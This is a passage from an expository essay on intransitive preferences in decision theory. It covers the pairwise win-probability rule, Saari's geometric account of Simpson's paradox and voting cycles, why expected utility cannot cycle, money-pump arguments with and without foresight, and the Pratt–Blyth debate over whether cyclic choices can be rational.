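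The rule also satisfies the formal version of the sure-thing principle that Baccelli and Hartmann call P2, under which a choice between two acts should not depend on results they have in common, because states in which two options pay the same are ties and favour neither. But the rule is not transitive, since the three portfolios form a cycle even when one set of shared events determines all their payments. It therefore violates the one assumption that Savage thought might be accepted even more readily than the sure-thing principle.

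Fishburn and LaValle, in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describe a general family of preferences of this kind. For each state, a function scores the result of f against the result of g, and exchanging the two reverses the sign of the score. A person prefers f if the probability-weighted average of the scores is positive. The model gives expected utility if the score is the difference in utility, and the pairwise rule if the score is +1 for any win, −1 for any loss and 0 for a tie.

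### A common geometric source

Saari gives the same explanation for both Simpson's paradox and cycles. Each comparison yields a lead, which is positive, negative or zero. The leads from three comparisons are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. The origin represents a tie in every comparison, and each of the eight regions around it represents a different combination of winners.

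If every comparison in the data is a tie, and small changes to the data can move the three leads in every direction, then those changes can reach all eight regions, including those that look contradictory.

In Simpson's paradox, the three leads compare treatments f and g among severe cases, among mild cases and overall. Suppose both treatments cure 20 percent of severe cases and 80 percent of mild ones, and half of each treatment's patients are severe cases. The treatments then tie in all three comparisons. If g's recovery rate rises by one point in each group, and the share of severe cases among f's patients falls from 50 to 45 percent, g leads in both groups but f leads overall, by 53 percent to 51. If the two treatments had to have equal shares of severe cases, the overall lead would be an average of the other two. The contradictory regions, where one treatment leads in both groups but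 trails overall, would then be impossible to reach.

For a cycle, the leads are A over B, B over C, and C over A. If all six rankings of the three options are equally likely, every pair ties. Raising the probability of each of Condorcet's three rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) by a small amount t, and lowering that of the other three by t each, makes A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each with probability 1/2 + t. Average payments can't form such a cycle, because the three differences between them add up to zero and so can't all be positive.

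Whole regions of data give these results, so a slight change in the numbers usually leaves the paradox intact. Saari also shows that more comparisons allow more elaborate conflicts. In a drug trial that covers universities and private laboratories in two cities, the new drug can do better at every facility, worse in each city and better overall. In another example, two players roll weighted dice, and the loser pays the difference between the rolls, or its square, cube or fourth power. One can weight the dice to give any combination of favourites under the four payment schemes, with either die more likely to win.

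Saari's argument shows that such data exist, but not that they are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which fewer than 3 percent of random tables showed a Simpson reversal.

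## What the paradox shows about expected utility

Expected utility, like average payment, can't produce a cycle because it gives each option a single number that doesn't depend on the other options available. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. The pairwise rule can produce a cycle because an option's score under it depends on which rival the option is compared with.

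Fishburn and LaValle's scores make the difference exact. For the pairwise rule, the score s(x, y) is +1 if x is greater than y, −1 if x is less than y and 0 if they are equal. The average of s(X, Y) is P(X > Y) − P(Y > X), and a person who follows the rule prefers X whenever this average is positive. Conrey and colleagues define "A beats B" for dice in the same way, by adding these scores over all pairs of faces.

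Now put a difference in utility, u(x) − u(y), in place of s(x, y). The average of a difference is the difference of the averages:

E[u(X) − u(Y)] = E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)].

Expected utility gives X and Y one number each and compares those numbers, so its ranking is transitive. Choosing the option more likely to do better uses only the sign of the difference between outcomes. This comparison can't be split into one number per option, because signs don't add up as differences do. Comparing 4 with 3 scores +1 and comparing 3 with 2 scores +1, but comparing 4 with 2 scores +1 rather than +2.

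In the earlier cycle, portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B always pays $3 million, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. One portfolio's lead over another is its probability of paying more minus its probability of paying less. The leads are 1/3 for A over B, 1/3 for B over C and 1/9 for C over A. They add up to 7/9, whereas the differences in expected utility for the same three pairs would add up to zero.

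Fishburn's nontransitive utility theory includes both comparisons as special cases. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) explain in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, the theory replaces the separate values u(A) and u(B) with a single value for the pair, u(A, B), which is positive if the person prefers A.

### A fixed opponent

A person can want to win and still maximise expected utility. Suppose the aim is to beat a benchmark T, which is independent of every option and stays the same whichever option the person chooses. Let the utility of a result x be its chance of beating T, with a tie counting as half a win:

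u(x) = P(T < x) + ½P(T = x).

An option's expected utility is then its chance of beating T, so ranking options by that chance ranks them by expected utility and can't produce a cycle.

For example, let the benchmark be an independent copy of A, B or C, each chosen with probability 1/3.

| Result, in $ millions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the benchmark pays this | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
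| Utility of this result | 1/18 | 4/18 | 9/18 | 14/18 | 17/18 |

A's expected utility is 2/3 × 14/18 + 1/3 × 1/18 = 29/54, compared with 27/54 for B and 25/54 for C. All three portfolios pay $3 million on average, but utility rises fastest in the middle of the range, where the benchmark usually falls. As a result, A's frequent $4 million payoff has nearly as much utility as C's rare $5 million payoff.

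The pairwise rule produces a cycle because the benchmark changes from one comparison to the next. Each portfolio, used as a fixed benchmark, gives a perfectly transitive ranking:

| Benchmark | Ranking by chance of beating it |
| --- | --- |
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters. A person who follows the pairwise rule switches between them when the rival portfolio changes. Bar-Hillel and Margalit likewise observe that ordering options by their chance of winning is transitive as long as the competition stays the same.

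If the benchmark depends on the same chance event as the options, the ranking is still transitive, but it may conflict with stochastic dominance. In the earlier die example, Y pays k + 0.5 when the die lands on k, and X beats Y on five rolls out of six. If Y is the benchmark, an option that always pays 0.1 less than Y ranks below X because it never beats Y, even though it stochastically dominates X.

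### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose someone who follows the pairwise rule holds portfolio B. A trader offers to exchange it for A for a small fee, and the person accepts because A beats B. The trader then offers C for A, and then B for C, with the same kind of fee each time. The person accepts both offers, and now has B again but has paid three fees.

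The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The person's preferences form a cycle, and trading doesn't change them.
- The person will pay at least a small fee to exchange an option for one they prefer.
- They judge each trade separately, by comparing what they hold with what the trader offers.
- They would rather have B than B minus the fees, and they could have kept B for nothing.
- Preferences that make someone pay for what they could have kept for nothing are irrational.

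A strict follower of the pairwise rule would pay a fee of $999,999 for each trade, so the objection that a preference can be too weak to be worth paying for doesn't apply. Whenever one portfolio pays more than another, it pays at least $1 million more, so the fee doesn't change any win probability. Fees already paid don't matter either, because they reduce both sides of the next comparison equally. After three trades, the person would own the original portfolio, worth $3 million, and have paid $2,999,997 in fees.

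Requiring a higher win probability before trading doesn't reliably stop the money pump. A threshold of 3/4 works for independent options, because they can't form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 3/4 or more. But Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that a person who compares twelve options on twelve qualities can have cyclic preferences even if they require an advantage on eleven of the qualities. Twelve gambles on one roll of a twelve-sided die can form the same kind of cycle if each pays $1 more than the next on eleven faces and $11 less on the remaining one.

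Bar-Hillel and Margalit's main objection is that the pump doesn't work in a contest. Suppose a fund manager holds A and gets a bonus for beating a rival who holds B. A beats B with probability 2/3. If a trader offers C in exchange for A, the manager should refuse, because C beats B with probability only 1/3. It doesn't matter that C would probably beat A, because nobody else holds A.

The trader could also offer to change the rival's portfolio, but the manager would stop paying for changes after reaching the contest with the best odds, either A against B or B against C. The money pump works only on someone who keeps what the portfolio pays and still judges each portfolio only by whether it is likely to beat the one they would give up.

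### Seeing the whole menu

One possible reply is that a person who can see all three portfolios need not keep exchanging them in a cycle. A is the most likely of the three to pay the most, with probability 4/9, so someone who starts with B should exchange it for A and stop.

That is sensible, but it replaces the pairwise rule with the whole-menu rule. The pairwise rule still favours C over A, and the person refuses C only because B is also on the menu. As long as the menu stays the same, their ranking is A, C, B, which is transitive. So they avoid the pump by giving up the cycle, which doesn't show that the cycle was harmless. The reply also fails if the trader shows only two portfolios at a time, because the two rules then agree.

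Foresight is another way out. A person who knows all the offers in advance can work backwards from the last one. If they held C, they would pay to exchange it for B. Accepting C in exchange for A therefore means ending up with B minus a fee, which is worse than A, so they stop at A. But foresight doesn't always lead to A. If the person starts with A and the trader offers C, then B, then A for a fee, the same reasoning makes them stop at C.

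Rabinowicz devised a pump that foresight can't stop in *Money pump with foresight* (2000), in which the trader repeats any offer that the person refuses. A person who works backwards through it has to trust their own future judgement even after making an irrational choice, which is a questionable assumption. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that doesn't require this. It applies directly to the three portfolios. The person starts with A and knows that the trader will make up to three offers:

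1. Pay a fee to keep A, and end the trading.
2. If you refused, exchange A for B at no charge, and end the trading.
3. If you refused again, exchange A for C at no charge.

At the third offer, the person would take C, because it beats A. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to C, so they would accept it and take B, which beats C. This means that refusing the first offer would lead to B. A beats B even after the fee, so the person pays the fee for A, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

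Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) accepts that paying at the start may seem reasonable, given what the person expects to do later. The argument targets the structure of the person's preferences, because that structure prevents them from relying on themselves to keep A.

The whole-menu rule doesn't solve the problem on its own. Someone might plan to refuse every offer because A is the best of the three. But by the last offer B is gone, and C is more likely than A to pay more. A person who foresees this will pay the fee at the start, while one who doesn't will avoid the fee but end up with C, contrary to their plan.

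The person can keep A without paying only by sticking to the original ranking after B is no longer available. *Money-Pump Arguments* rules this out with decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now doesn't depend on parts of the decision that can no longer be reached. One can reject this principle, since people do carry out plans, but a person who carries out this plan acts throughout on the transitive ranking A, C, B.

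### Indecision

Cyclic preferences also cause trouble when there is no trader to exploit them. A person who follows the pairwise rule and has to choose one of the three portfolios will prefer another portfolio to each one. Rubinstein and Segal describe such a person as "frozen" and likely to revise their preferences until the cycle disappears.

The person could compare two portfolios, discard the loser, and compare the winner with the third. This always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the order of comparison. If A and C come first, C wins and then loses to B. If B and C come first, B wins and then loses to A. The portfolio that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Bar-Hillel and Margalit regard this as the only disadvantage that cycles still have in contests, since an organiser can arrange the matches to favour a particular competitor.

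Someone who compares portfolios by sampling can avoid a cycle by choosing the order of the comparisons well. Rubinstein and Segal consider a person who remembers each draw for one further comparison and then forgets it. If this person compares B with C, then C with A, and then A with B, no cycle can occur, because B always pays the same and forgetting its first draw doesn't matter.

A different answer to indecision is to choose at random, taking A with probability 3/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 3/7. The mixture's lead over each portfolio is the weighted average of its components' leads:

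- Over A: 1/7 × (−1/3) + 3/7 × 1/9 = 0
- Over B: 3/7 × 1/3 + 3/7 × (−1/3) = 0
- Over C: 3/7 × (−1/9) + 1/7 × 1/3 = 0

None of the three portfolios beats the mixture, and neither does any other mixture of them. Each portfolio's weight is proportional to the lead between the other two. C's lead over A is the smallest, so B gets the smallest weight. In rock, paper, scissors, the leads are equal, so the same calculation gives each choice a weight of 1/3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an unbeaten mixture for any finite set of options.

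So the pairwise rule can recommend something from a menu that contains a cycle, as long as the menu includes mixtures. But the recommendation lasts only until the person makes the draw. If the draw selects A, they will want to exchange A for C. This doesn't matter in a contest where both players must choose at the same time, because by then it is too late to exchange. A person choosing alone has to decide not to reconsider, as in the trader's series of offers.

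### Is it the same option each time?

Perhaps the pairwise rule never produces a real cycle. The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks "A against B" and "A against C" are different options. On this view, a person who follows the rule prefers A-against-B to B-against-A, B-against-C to C-against-B, and C-against-A to A-against-C. No option appears twice, so there is no cycle. The six options also have a natural transitive order by win probability, from 2/3 for A-against-B and B-against-C down to 1/3 for B-against-A and C-against-B.

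The economist Paul Anand objects that redescribing options in this way would leave transitivity unable to rule out any pattern of choice. Anyone with cyclic choices could say that an option changes whenever the alternative to it changes, so defenders of transitivity could not use it to criticise anyone.

*Money-Pump Arguments* addresses the same difficulty, which arises when a person claims that "A, paid for when I could have kept it for nothing" is a different outcome from "A, minus a fee". It treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Transitivity then has content again, but only given a judgement about what people may reasonably care about.

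Baron's description is right for the fund manager. Holding A against a rival's B brings the bonus with probability 2/3, and holding A against a rival's C brings it with probability 4/9, so these are different prospects on anyone's account. For an investor who will keep the payment, $4 million buys the same things whether the rejected portfolio was B or C. The investor can distinguish the two cases only by caring about the rejected portfolio itself, for example through regret. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to distinguish "A, minus a fee" from the same outcome when A was available for free. Defenders of comparative preferences would dispute such a strict limit on what may matter to a person.

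### Pratt's criticism and the defence of cycles

The statistician John Pratt criticized Blyth most directly, in a comment in the same 1972 volume of the journal. Bar-Hillel and Margalit quote it at length. Pratt complained that Blyth repeatedly showed a conflict between a way of choosing and an axiom, and then blamed the axiom. Pratt thought the examples instead "expose the weaknesses in superficially plausible preference criteria".

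Bar-Hillel and Margalit side with Blyth. They argue that people have a right to maximise whatever they want, even if this leads to cyclic choices. Their best example is Blyth's three runners, where the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first. A bettor who backs the likelier winner in each two-runner race will choose in a cycle, and any other choices would be mistakes. Butler et al. add that businesses reward people for beating a rival, and that transitive theories are presented without any warning that they exclude such preferences.

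The claim about the bettor is right, but the example doesn't conflict with expected utility. The bettor gets either a prize or nothing, and always chooses the bet with the higher chance of the prize. The bettor doesn't receive the runners' times, so a cycle among the runners isn't a cycle among the bettor's outcomes.

Pratt's criticism is much stronger against Blyth's pie example, where the diner eats the pie he chooses. Bar-Hillel and Margalit concede most of this. They say people would rather eat a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is. They call the example psychologically implausible but not incoherent, since somebody could in principle care only about having picked the better pie.

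They offer a more realistic case with three gambles on three equally likely events:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Every gamble has the same distribution, so expected utility ranks them equally. But suppose a person compares what they get with what they would have got from the other gamble, and being $100 ahead in two cases pleases them more than being $200 behind in one case hurts. That person will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Their choices can depend on the size of each difference, unlike choices made by the pairwise rule, as long as they give large differences less than proportional weight.

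In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) defends some intransitive preferences on similar grounds, arguing that the utility of a difference need not be linear and that choice is essentially comparative. Baumann accepts that this can lead to hard choices but denies that it leads to scepticism about rational choice.

A person who cycles among the three gambles loses nothing if each switch is free, because all three offer the same chances of the same amounts. The person can lose by paying to switch, or by applying the same habit of comparison to options that are not equally good. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that people who can train themselves to be less swayed by regret or competitiveness may get better results.
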